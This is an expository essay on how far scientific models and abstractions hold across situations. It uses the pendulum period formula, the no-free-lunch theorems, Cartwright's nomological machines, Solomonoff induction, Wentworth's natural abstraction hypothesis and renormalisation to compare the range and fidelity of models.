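# How far models and abstractions carry across situations, and how to compare their range and fidelity

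## What are the range and the fidelity of a model?

A model is a structure that an agent uses to predict or explain part of the world, such as a physicist's equation or a driver's rough sense of how long the car takes to stop. No model that an agent can use is correct in every situation, but some hold in far more situations than others. Newton's laws of motion work for cricket balls and moons, and become noticeably inaccurate only at speeds near that of light or in other extreme conditions. A rule for how much taller a tomato plant grows with an extra litre of water may not hold in the next garden. Philosophers of science, causal modellers, decision theorists and researchers who study artificial agents have all tried to explain this difference, mostly in separate vocabularies. The two main notions are *fidelity*, which is how closely a model matches the thing it is about in a given situation,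 and *range*, which is the set of situations in which the model's error stays small enough for the user's purpose.

Philosophers call the thing a model is about its target system. An inaccurate model of a target is still a model of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires any theory of scientific representation to allow for this. What a model is about is therefore a separate question from how well it represents its target.

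An *abstraction* is a description that keeps some variables of a detailed system and drops or merges the rest, together with the map from the detailed system to the description. For example, a fully detailed description of a pendulum would give the position of every atom in it. The usual abstraction keeps only the angle between the cord and the vertical, and the map calculates that angle from the positions of the atoms. Philosophers disagree about whether an abstraction may contain falsehoods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, some use the word only for leaving a property out without saying anything false about it, as when a model of the planets' orbits omits their colour, while others also use it for neglecting a factor that makes a difference. Deliberate distortion, such as treating ice as frictionless, is called idealization. Most working models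 both abstract and idealize, including the pendulum formula below.

A *situation* is one setting in which someone may use a model, consisting of a system, its conditions and any action taken on it. A lead bob let go at 30 degrees on a one-metre cord is one situation, and the same bob let go at 60 degrees is another. Many authors call this an "environment".

### The pendulum formula and where it stops working

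School textbooks give the period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing across and back, as T₀ = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the cord and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula leaves out the size of the swing. Galileo thought the size made no difference to the period, which is nearly true for small swings.

Gravity pulls the bob back towards the bottom in proportion to sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical, so the equation of motion is d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ. The formula for the pendulum's period comes from replacing sin θ with θ, which makes the equation much easier to solve. The two are almost equal at small angles, but θ is always larger, so the simplified equation overstates the pull and the bob returns too soon. The formula therefore understates the true period for every swing, and by more as the swing widens.

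Without the substitution, the period depends on an integral that has no expression in elementary functions. Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*, writes it as a series:

T/T₀ = 1 + x²/4 + 9x⁴/64 + …, with x = sin(θ₀/2),

where θ₀ is the amplitude, the largest angle the bob reaches from the vertical. At 10 degrees x² is about 0.0076, so the true period is longer than the formula's by about 0.19%. The exact values run as follows.

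| Amplitude | True period ÷ formula's period | Error, as a share of the true period |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.0019 | 0.2% |
| 30° | 1.0174 | 1.7% |
| 60° | 1.0732 | 6.8% |
| 90° | 1.1803 | 15.3% |

Whether the formula holds at 30 degrees depends on the *tolerance*, the largest error that a user accepts for a given purpose (philosophers of science speak of a "fidelity criterion"). With a tolerance of 1%, the formula's range ends near 23 degrees, and with 5%, it ends near 51. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, had in mind students with stopwatches, whose timing is good to about 0.1%, and for them the formula fails above 7 degrees. A range exists only relative to a tolerance, so a claim that a model "holds" in a setting is incomplete unless it includes one.

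Donal Khosrowi (2018) reaches a similar point in *Getting Serious about Shared Features* by examining the idea that a good model shares features with its target and asking what counts as sharing. If a model shares a feature only when the model's value for it is identical to the target's, many successful models share hardly any features with the world. Accepting close values instead requires a threshold for how close they must be.

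The tolerance also has to be set for a particular quantity. At 45 degrees the formula's error in the period is under 4%, but the error adds up with each swing. Graber-Mitchell (2018), in *Finding the period of a simple pendulum*, points out that after about 13 swings the predicted pendulum is half a period out, at the opposite end of its arc from the real one. To predict where the bob will be after 100 swings, to within a tenth of a period, the error per swing must stay under 0.1%. A user who accepted amplitudes up to 20 degrees would then be limited to 7. Clocks need even greater accuracy. A grandfather clock's pendulum has an amplitude of about 3 degrees, where the formula's error is less than 0.02%, but that still amounts to roughly 15 seconds a day.

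The "true" periods in the table belong to an ideal pendulum, with a weightless cord and no air, so the table compares one model with a better one. Engineers often do this. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls whatever a model is checked against its "referent", and allows a higher-fidelity model to serve as one. But an estimate of fidelity is only as good as the referent. Lima and Arun found that in older measurements of real pendulums, the periods at amplitudes above 35 degrees were systematically too long, which they attributed to air resistance. Their own pendulum, a 0.4 kg lead cylinder on a metre and a half of sewing thread, came much closer to the ideal curve.

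NASA also distinguishes a model's "domain of validation" from its "limits". The domain of validation is the region of inputs over which the model's results compare well with the referent, and it is the nearest engineering counterpart of range. The limits are the widest bounds within which the model produces any result at all. The pendulum formula gives a period for a swing of any size, even beyond 90 degrees, where a bob on a cord soon stops following a circle. The formula doesn't include the amplitude, so nothing in its output changes at 23 degrees or at 51, and a user who has only the formula cannot tell where its range ends.

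*Precision* is something else again. It is how finely a model specifies its parameters, whether or not they are right. Galileo's law of free fall puts the height of a drop at 4.9 times the square of the time taken, in metres and seconds. Writing 4.903325 in place of 4.9 makes the law more precise. On Mars, where gravity is much weaker, both versions are badly wrong, and the precise one is no nearer. (Whether extra precision costs a model some of its generality is a question with a literature of its own.)

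### Matching behaviour and matching causes

So far fidelity has meant getting the numbers right. *Getting Serious About Similarity* (Weisberg, 2012) distinguishes a system's attributes, which are its states and the patterns they form, from the mechanisms that generate them. Fidelity can be divided in the same way. *Dynamical fidelity* is how closely a model's output matches the behaviour of its target. *Representational fidelity* is how closely the model's inner structure matches the causal structure that produces that behaviour.

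A model can match a pattern while getting the mechanism behind it wrong. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation from the 1970s is an example. Schelling put two types of individual on a grid. Each wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be of its own type, and moves to the nearest empty square if fewer are. In a run that Weisberg describes, 2,000 individuals start out scattered at random on a grid of 51 by 51 squares and are in segregated clusters after 14 steps. Philadelphia has clusters too, and with suitable preferences the model can reproduce whatever degree of separation a census measures there. But Weisberg thinks real residents almost certainly do not all share one simple preference the way the individuals in the model do.

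How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Schelling wanted to show that mild preferences *could* segregate a city, and any plausible mechanism is enough to show that. A city government that wants to know what a new housing policy would change needs a model of the mechanism actually at work, because the policy acts on that mechanism.

A theory that explains more can also predict less accurately. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, discuss a simple rule that gives a plant's height as the sum of two terms, one for water and one for fertilizer. They remark that a theory of the plant's physiology would show much more of what height depends on, but might predict height less accurately than the crude rule does in the conditions where the rule works.

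Causal structure in a model is useful when somebody acts on the system. An *intervention* is an action that sets a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes. Hitchcock and Woodward add that the action must affect the outcome only through that variable. Watering a plant from a can is an intervention on the amount of water, but watering it with a high-pressure hose that breaks the stem is not, because the broken stem also harms the plant. A bare list of periods measured on one pendulum clock has excellent dynamical fidelity for that clock when it is left alone, probably better than the pendulum formula's. But if someone shortens the cord by ten centimetres, the list is useless, while the formula still gives the new period because it includes length as a cause.

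A model's range under interventions can have gaps. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a deliberately flawed version of Galileo's law by adding the product (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) to the height h. The product is zero at each listed height, so the flawed law agrees exactly with Galileo's at those heights, but it can be very wrong between them. The list can be as long as one likes. They compare the result to a stopped watch, which is right twice a day, so they require a relationship to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. Counting the situations in which a model is accurate is therefore a poor way to judge its range, because an agent that changes a variable slightly needs the model to hold at nearby values too.

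### Actual situations and possible ones

A model's range depends on which situations we count. *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (Matthewson and Weisberg, 2009) distinguishes generality over actual targets from generality over possible ones.

A model's range over actual situations can change while its range over possible situations stays the same, as happened with pendulum clocks. The first ones, from the 1650s, swung through arcs of about 100 degrees, or 50 to either side, where the simple formula for the period is off by nearly 5%. Around 1670 a new mechanism, the anchor escapement, cut the arc to between 4 and 6 degrees, where the error is at most about 0.02%. With a tolerance of 1%, the formula went from failing for the typical pendulum clock to holding for it, because clockmakers had changed the clocks. Its range over possible situations was still every swing up to about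 23 degrees to either side.

Hitchcock and Woodward make a different distinction, between extending a generalization to *other systems* and extending it to *other states of the same system*. They argue that the second makes an explanation deep, because explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on, and that requires saying how the same system would have behaved under different conditions. A law that covered every clock in Europe at its usual swing, but at no other swing, would apply to many systems while giving only a shallow explanation of each.

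Possible situations also matter because agents use models to choose between actions. An agent predicts what each action would lead to and then takes one, so the situations that the other actions would have produced never occur. If the model is wrong about those situations, the agent can choose badly even when the model is accurate in every situation that does occur.

### The agent's model and the observer's description of it

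Fidelity can mean how well an agent's model matches the world or how well an observer's description of the agent matches the agent, and it is easy to confuse the two.

Range and fidelity both appear in *World model*, a short text from agent foundations, the field that tries to describe mathematically what agents are and how they reason. A world model here is an agent's internal model of its surroundings, used to predict the outcomes of the actions the agent could take. It cannot be a perfect copy, so a definition needs to allow for some error. The error could be expressed as a single number or, if models can be wrong in ways that can't be compared, as a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. The text also names a core problem of AI safety, how people can tell which abstractions an AI system is using, which concerns understanding the system itself rather than how well an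 agent's model matches the world.

Suppose a clockmaker calculates every pendulum's period with the formula 2π√(L/g), and two observers want to know how the clockmaker does it. The first observer thinks the clockmaker uses this formula. That hypothesis has perfect fidelity to the clockmaker because it predicts all the clockmaker's answers, including the mistakes, such as an error of nearly 7% for a 60-degree swing. The second observer thinks the clockmaker uses the exact integral, which describes pendulums very well but mispredicts the clockmaker's answers for large swings. Below 7 degrees, the two hypotheses differ by less than 0.1%. If the clockmaker rounds to the nearest percent, the observers can't find out which hypothesis is right by asking about such small swings, so they have to ask about a larger one, such as 60 degrees.

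## Why is no model correct in every situation?

The simple pendulum formula fails for wide swings, and the exact integral that corrects it fails once air slows the bob. People who generalize from such cases usually quote the British statistician George Box, who used "All models are wrong but some are useful" as a heading in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979), a paper he had presented at a US Army Research Office workshop in 1978.

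Box's example is the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. No real gas obeys it exactly. Carbon dioxide at 0 °C and ordinary pressure takes up about 0.7% less room than the law predicts, and at 20 °C and about 57 atmospheres it condenses into a liquid with roughly a seventh of the predicted volume. Box still valued the law because it is often close and comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. He thought there was no need to ask whether such a model is true.

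Box wrote that it would be very remarkable if a *simple* model represented a real system exactly. Making the model more complicated doesn't solve the problem. A statistician who assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve may learn that large errors are more common than that, then that the errors are skewed to one side, then that each error depends on the one before. Adding a parameter can fix each of these flaws, but Box called the process endless because there is always another flaw to fix.

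Box used "wrong" to mean inexact, which amounts to setting the tolerance at zero. A model could be inexact everywhere yet always within 1%, and for a user who accepts 1% it would be correct in every situation. The statistician Thad Tarpey objected to the slogan on related grounds in a 2009 talk, *All Models are Right, Most are Useless* (2012). He argued that a model is a means of getting information out of data, and that calling it wrong because it is an approximation misleads people. Some models are also correct everywhere because they rule nothing out, such as "the pendulum will come back or it won't". The claim to test is therefore that no model that makes definite predictions stays within a useful tolerance in every situation. Box's remark doesn't establish that, but several different arguments might.

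### The world is too big to copy

An agent's memory is only part of the world that the agent models. A memory of n bits has at most 2ⁿ states, and the world has more because it also contains things outside the memory. At least two states of the world must therefore leave the memory in the same state. If the agent has to predict something that differs between those two, it will be wrong in one of them.

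In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Richard Levins (1966) considered what it would take to approach a one-to-one model of an ecosystem. Such a model would have to cover genes, ages, physiology, several species and a changing environment all at once. Levins guessed that it would need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags, and hundreds of parameters. Many of the parameters would take a lifetime each to measure, and some had no clear definition. The equations had no analytical solution and were too large for the computers of the day to solve. Even if someone solved them, the solution would consist of quotients of sums of products of parameters, which would mean nothing to a biologist.

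Computers have removed one of these difficulties, since they now routinely solve systems of that size numerically. Measurement is still slow because it has to wait for the fish to breed. The lack of an intelligible formula matters to a biologist who wants to understand the ecosystem, but a fishery can use a prediction of next year's catch without one. Even a hundred equations would be far from a copy of the ecosystem, since they would leave out nearly everything about the individual animals.

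Leaving something out of a model is often harmless, but whether it is depends on the question. The founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, though they knew real environments vary, because they were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. As Levins points out, a selection pressure that varies between 0.001 and 0.01 has effects somewhere between those of constant pressures at the two values, so the variation didn't matter for their question. Levins and his colleagues were asking how populations adapt to varied environments, so assuming a constant environment would have left out what they were studying.

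The size argument rules out a complete record of the world's state, but not a correct law, because a law can be short and still cover endless cases. In a world with strong enough regularities, a small agent might be right about everything it needs to predict.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Logic alone does not guarantee any regularities. The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, describe what happens to a learner that assumes none. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose each of n possible inputs has one of k labels, and a learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Then exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit what it has seen, and at any unseen input each of the k labels is correct for an equal share of those functions.

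A lamp with two switches is about the smallest interesting case. The switches have four settings (n = 4), and each setting has one of two labels, on or off (k = 2). Someone has tried three settings (m = 3), and the lamp stayed off each time. That leaves 2¹ = 2 possibilities, because the lamp could be on or off at the fourth setting.

| Switch A | Switch B | Tried? | If the lamp needs both switches up | If the bulb is dead |
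|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | yes | off | off |
| down | up | yes | off | off |
| up | down | yes | off | off |
| up | up | no | on | off |

There are 16 functions that assign "on" or "off" to each of four settings. Whatever the results for the first three settings, two functions fit them, one giving "on" for the fourth setting and the other giving "off". Any method of guessing the fourth result from the first three is therefore right for exactly 8 of the 16 functions.

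Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a similar example in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, about predicting whether each morning's oatmeal will be tasty. Three mornings have eight possible histories and 128 rules for predicting each morning's result from the earlier ones. Every rule, sensible or silly, is right all three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three histories and never in one.

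The number of rival functions becomes enormous with more inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, where a learner has seen it send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, sends 0 to 0, while x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, sends 0 to 9. (Hitchcock and Woodward's flawed version of Galileo's law relies on the same trick.) Both functions fit the three observations equally well, so the preference for the obvious guess comes from the person guessing.

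The theorem is much less alarming than it looks, because it gives every function equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress the importance of that assumption. If all labellings are equally likely, past observations don't help predict the label of an unseen input, so learning is impossible and all learners are equally bad. A real lamp is far more likely to need both switches up, or to have a dead bulb, than to follow an arbitrary rule, and a learner built on that assumption will do better than one that isn't. The theorem doesn't limit how widely a model can hold in a world with regularities, and Wolpert did not claim that it does. He writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that a learner's performance depends on how well its assumptions match the real world.

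Wolpert argued that anyone who relies on a learning method needs a formal reason to think it suits the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must himself justify weighting all functions equally, and has not. They seem right, but past success can't justify a learning method without some prior assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function, chosen at random from all those on the numbers 0 to 18, and survives the day only if its output equals that day's input. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. When a new input arrives on the fourth day, 1 in 19 survives, the rate expected by chance. Selection helps with new inputs only if some functions were already more common than others in the original population.

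Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that doesn't depend on averaging over situations. Any method that learns from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. For example, if the lamp lights only when both switches are up, a learner that answers "off" for that setting is wrong, and one that always answers "on" for it is right.

### Laws that need an arrangement

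If a model's range depends on regularities, it matters where they come from. One answer is that the world is simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls this the flat-footed view and suggests that part of the explanation lies in how people classify things and collect data about them. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long defended a more radical position. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that laws arise only under very special arrangements, and that outside those arrangements some things behave only roughly regularly and others not regularly at all.

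In *Where do laws of nature come from?*, Cartwright calls such an arrangement a nomological machine. It is a fixed enough set of components, with stable enough capacities, in a stable enough environment, which produces regular behaviour when it runs repeatedly. In a grandfather clock, for example, the case keeps out draughts and the escapement keeps the swing small, so the pendulum formula is almost exact. She thinks that laws of physics hold only relative to such machines, some of which, like the solar system, occur naturally.

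Nancy Cartwright's best-known example of a situation that mechanics doesn't model well is a thousand-dollar bill blowing about a square in Vienna, which she took from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Most physicists would reply that the bill obeys Newton's laws just as a clock does, and that the forces of the air on it are too complicated to calculate. In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, Cartwright calls the view she opposes fundamentalism. She distinguishes it from realism, since she accepts that science gives real knowledge of particular domains, but she denies that success with clocks and planets is evidence about the banknote.

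The physicists have a good argument. Newton's laws worked for the first spacecraft, which were a new kind of arrangement, and laws that held only in the old arrangements would not be expected to work there. Cartwright can answer that a spacecraft in near-empty space is unusually well shielded from interference. The evidence doesn't settle the dispute, but on either view an agent has no model that predicts where the bill will land.

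Saying that a law holds "under the right conditions" risks being empty if the right conditions are whichever ones make the law hold. Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, address this old problem by looking for the machine that generates the law. This works well for a clock, because a clockmaker can list the parts and check them without first asking whether the law holds. It is much harder for an economy or a cell.

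### Models with no error bound

David Chapman, who writes the website Meaningness, thinks that only a minority of models can be understood as approximations. One of these is the model of an amplifier in which the output voltage is a constant multiple of the input voltage, plus an offset. This is nearly true as long as the input stays small, and an engineer can specify how small and quantify the largest error within those limits. A guitarist can push the amplifier beyond them, and at high enough voltages components start to melt and the error has no bound.

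Most useful models don't have a numerical margin of error. Chapman gives the example of a stretch of DNA, which may be a gene, not be one, or "sort of" be one, but is never a gene to within 5%. Models in molecular biology usually work, and when they fail, the cause is often something in the cell that nobody had considered. Chapman calls the things that must be in place for a model to work its "usualness conditions", and thinks that in most cases nobody can list them all. Even computer chips, which engineers design to match their models, sometimes fail because a cosmic ray hits a transistor.

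If Chapman is right, a model's range is harder to determine than the pendulum example suggests. Yes-or-no predictions have no numerical error, but a user can still count how often they are wrong and set a tolerance for that. The unknown conditions are a more serious problem. We can calculate the limits of the pendulum formula's range by checking it against a better model, but a biologist usually has no better model and finds the limits only when a prediction fails.

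Chapman also complains that people quote Box's remark to dismiss such problems, as if everyone already knew that models are wrong and nothing followed from it. But Box did worry about failures that nobody notices. One example in his 1979 paper is a standard test for comparing the spread of several sets of measurements. The test assumes that the data follow a bell curve, and Box warned that departures too slight for the usual checks to detect can invalidate its results.

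### Could an exact law of physics be the exception?

None of these arguments rules out an exact and universal law of physics. The size argument does not apply to a short law, the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to a lawful world, and Cartwright's case does not settle the question. Many physicists expect such a law to exist.

The exact law may be true of every situation, but an agent can use it as a model in at most a few, because predicting anything with it also requires knowing the state of the system. The pendulum bob that Lima and Arun used, 0.4 kg of lead, contains about 1.2 × 10²⁴ atoms. Even if atoms were classical particles, giving the position and velocity of each would take about 7 × 10²⁴ numbers, not counting the thread and the air. Atoms in fact obey quantum mechanics, where the information needed to describe a joint state grows exponentially with the number of particles.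 So anyone who wants the period uses the angle of the cord instead, which is an abstraction with a limited range.

A universal theory might not be worth the effort even if people could use it. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2016), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, compare someone who insists on one to a shopper who drives hundreds of miles to a store that sells pickles, sunscreen and refrigerators, when nearby shops sell the same goods for less. The shopper gains only in never having to choose a shop. An agent that can tell which of its models suits the situation loses little by keeping several instead of one universal theory.

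### Solomonoff's universal mixture

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that comes much closer to being a real exception. It starts from every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, written as 0s and 1s, and each gets a starting weight, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. The predictor then uses the weighted mixture

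ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x),

where μᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to the sequence x, and wᵢ is its weight. In the best-known form, shorter programs get larger weights.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that bounds the mixture's loss. A predictor's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. The mixture's probability ξ(x) is a sum that includes the term wᵢμᵢ(x), so it is at least that large. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ wᵢ, however long the sequence. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of 1/1024, the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than a predictor that used the true hypothesis from the start. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, drew on this theory to argue that one universal bias is enough for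 all interesting problems.

The mixture can still be wrong in particular situations. The bound applies to the total loss, so early predictions can be bad. In the case of the lamp, the mixture would give more weight to whichever possibility has the shorter program, and if the other one were true, its prediction would be wrong. The mixture also assumes that a program could generate the observations, which may not be true.

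The ideal mixture has a decisive problem, which is that nobody can run it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the reason in 1963. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we run the program and write down the bit to which it gives the lower probability, or either bit if there is a tie. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the bit that comes next a probability of more than one half. So no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence, and since the ideal mixture does, it can't be computable.

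Approximating the ideal predictor doesn't avoid this problem, because a program that cuts the calculation short is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats all of those. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the ideal is out of reach but defend it as a standard. They prove that another predictor can substantially beat their version of the ideal only if that predictor's code already contains information about the data, and they cite evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate the ideal. Sterkenburg doubts that calling a system an approximation explains much, because any computable method counts as one under a suitable choice of programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues make this choice less arbitrary by tying it to the information the agent already has. Their standard may be a good one for judging learners, but it doesn't give any agent a model that works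 in every situation.

### The version that can be proved

Putnam's construction also gives the strongest form of the principle that survives. For every predictor that a computer can run, there is a possible environment in which it never does better than a coin toss, while another predictor that a computer can run gets every observation right. The second predictor runs the first and predicts the opposite. The first predictor's failure therefore isn't due to randomness in the environment, and it fails under any error tolerance strict enough to rule out coin-tossing. Such environments can arise in practice, for example when someone plays a guessing game against an opponent who has a copy of their method.

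This proof is about possible situations. A model that fails on a single contrived sequence isn't universal, even though it may be right about everything its user ever meets. For actual situations, the claim that no model is always correct rests on evidence such as Levins's unmeasured parameters and Chapman's unlisted conditions. That evidence is strong for ecosystems and cells but much weaker for planets.

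## Why do some abstractions hold in many situations?

If a clockmaker replaces a pendulum's lead bob with a brass one, every atom in the bob changes, but the angle of the cord is still enough to predict the next swing. The same abstraction works in other clocks, so the details it discards must make little difference. Researchers have several explanations for why this happens so often. The explanations apply under different conditions, and some have much more evidence than others.

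### Information lost over distance

John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, starts from the observation that people summarise a part of the world by keeping the information that matters far away from it. A driver two cars behind a lorry needs to know its position and speed, but can ignore the rattling of its bolts. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that for most systems, the information relevant far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself, so a short list of numbers can carry it. The hypothesis also includes the claim that human concepts are these summaries and that many other kinds of mind would arrive at the same ones. This claim about minds needs separate evidence from the claim about the world.

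Gas in a sealed box is the best example supporting the claim about the world. Even if molecules obeyed classical mechanics, each collision would multiply an error in a molecule's direction by roughly a hundred, so predicting its position after each further collision would require about two more decimal places in the starting measurements. A molecule of air collides several billion times a second. After a microsecond, an observer who began with a thousand decimal places can predict the molecule's position no better than one who knows only the volume of the box, the total energy and the number of molecules. Those three numbers stay fixed while the collisions scramble everything else, and they are nearly all an engineer needs to predict how the gas will push on a piston.

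Wentworth's Telephone theorem generalizes this. It applies to a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, where each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. For example, M₀ could be the temperature of a toaster, and the later stages could be layers of air increasingly far from it. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) is the number of bits by which knowing Mₙ reduces uncertainty about M₀. According to the theorem, the only information about M₀ that survives in the limit of a long chain is in quantities that pass unchanged from each stage to the next.

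Passing a message on can't add information about its source, so the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) never rises along the chain. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, and far enough along the chain each step loses almost no information.

The other part describes a step that loses nothing. The loss between M₁ and M₂ equals the information that M₁ would still give about M₀ to someone who already knew M₂. If that is zero, anyone who sees M₂ draws the same conclusions about M₀ as someone who saw M₁. For variables with finitely many values, *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states that the step loses nothing exactly when P(M₀ | m₁) = P(M₀ | m₂) for every pair of values m₁ and m₂ that can occur together. This shared probability distribution is the conserved quantity.

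For example, suppose the message is the results of two coin tosses. Each player passes on the first result perfectly but has a 10% chance of getting the second one wrong. The message starts with 2 bits of information. About 1.53 bits are left after one step, 1.08 after five and 1.01 after ten, and the total approaches the 1 bit that the first toss carries.

A quantity can also be preserved when no single copy of it is exact. Suppose a tailor cuts two strings to match the length of one, with a typical error of 1 mm each, throws the original away, and then does the same with each new string. After 20 rounds there are about a million strings, each typically 4.5 mm off the original length. Their average is typically only 1 mm off, and would be even after a thousand rounds. Once there are many strings, the new errors nearly cancel, so the average hardly changes from one round to the next.

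### What the Telephone theorem leaves open

The theorem is much weaker than the hypothesis Wentworth wanted it to support, and he has accepted most of the objections from other alignment researchers.

The largest gap is that the theorem gives no reason to expect the surviving information to be low-dimensional, meaning that it fits into a short list of numbers. The theorem also applies when a computer makes a chain of a million error-free copies of a photograph, and there all of the photograph's millions of bits survive. Wentworth conceded that he had assumed low dimension from experience with physics, and that it may not be true in general. Elsewhere he presents it as an empirical finding, and argues that something like it must be true fairly often for science to work as it does. That argument is reasonable, but scientists have made the most progress on systems that a few variables describe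 well, so their successes are a biased sample.

The theorem also applies only in the limit of an infinitely long chain, while most useful abstractions work at intermediate distances. A gear's speed matters to the next gear and to a nearby mechanic, but noise wipes it out long before it could matter in another galaxy. Wentworth's related theorem about information shared by many variables requires infinitely many of them, but a concept like "window" has to apply to a finite number of windows. Wentworth agreed that finite versions were needed and said he was working on them.

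Wentworth had also hoped to use the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a result in statistics. As he describes it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, if many variables are independent of one another given a low-dimensional summary, their probabilities follow one of a family of simple formulas that includes the bell curve. This would make abstractions much easier to compute. But the theorem assumes that such a summary exists, which the hypothesis is supposed to explain. He acknowledged this gap as well.

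Wentworth resisted the objection that the answer depends on how one divides up the world. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall, so that the position of one gives information about the position of the other. If a physicist instead describes the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, those two variables may give no information about each other, although nothing about the particles has changed. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which favours variables that each describe one small patch of space. But physicists also use midpoints, so he would need to explain why those should be excluded.

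A useful abstraction has to be readable as well as conserved, and mutual information doesn't measure how much computation reading takes. Some functions appear to be easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though each output comes from only one input. If every player in the game passed on a message encrypted with such a function, all the information would survive but nobody could use it.

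The hypothesis has been difficult to test directly. A direct test would simulate a physical system in detail and measure how many numbers are needed to summarize the information one part carries about distant parts. *Computing Natural Abstractions* explains that the exact calculation belongs to a class of counting problems thought to be even harder than NP-hard ones, and therefore uses networks in which every relation is linear with normally distributed noise. In randomly generated networks of this kind, the information shared by two distant regions of 110 variables each had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. This supports the claim about low dimension in a toy model, but a random network contains no familiar objects, such as trees or windows, to compare the summaries with.

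The next step was to treat more realistic systems as approximately linear within small regions, but this failed because of chaos. Wentworth explains in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that a chaotic system wanders far from its starting point and later comes back arbitrarily close to it, so nobody can tell from a small region what information chaos will destroy. By early 2023, about two years into the project, there had still been no major experiment. Wentworth answered that he had run simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits. He added that it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing while the theory is unfinished. Working on the theory first may be sensible, but the general claim still rests mostly on examples such as the gas.

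### Insensitivity to detail

Physicists have a better-tested explanation for some of the same examples. In *renormalisation*, they repeatedly replace a detailed description with a coarser one and track how the model's parameters change. Parameters that shrink at each step eventually stop mattering, so systems that differ only in those parameters behave alike at large scales.

Suppose a particle moves along a row of sites under one of two rules. The first rule moves it one site left or right at each step with equal probability. The second leaves it in place three quarters of the time and otherwise moves it two sites in a random direction. The difference is obvious after a single step, but after 100 steps the typical distance from the start is 10 sites under both rules, and the chance of being more than 20 sites away is about 3.5% under both. The results agree because the rules have the same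 average movement and the same rate of spreading, and their other differences have little effect after many steps.

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured how quickly such details fade. Their particles could stay put or hop to any of the six nearest sites, which gives seven parameters, all set to 1/7. They calculated the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameters would show up in the data:

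g_μν = −Σ P(x) ∂² log P(x) / ∂θ_μ ∂θ_ν,

where P(x) is the probability of observing x and the θs are the parameters. The eigenvectors of this matrix are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue measures how sensitive the data are to that combination. A combination with an eigenvalue a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times as much data to measure.

After one step, all seven eigenvalues equal 1, so every parameter matters equally. As the number of steps t grows, the eigenvalues separate. Machta and colleagues derived a formula for how each one changes when the particles have no overall drift, which gives the following.

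| What the combination controls | Eigenvalue grows as | From 100 to 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | t^1.5 | 1,000 times larger |
| Drift to one side | t^0.5 | 10 times larger |
| Rate of spreading | t^−0.5 | 10 times smaller |
| Lopsidedness | t^−1.5 | 1,000 times smaller |
| Heaviness of the tails | t^−2.5 | 100,000 times smaller |

The first three combinations are the three terms of the diffusion equation, which describes ink spreading in water and many other processes. Spreading becomes harder to measure too, but the details below it in the table fade faster, and a random process with zero spreading can't have any of those details. That is why the same short equation works for so many substances. We can predict how a drop of ink spreads without knowing the shape of a water molecule, and we can't work out that shape from the spread.

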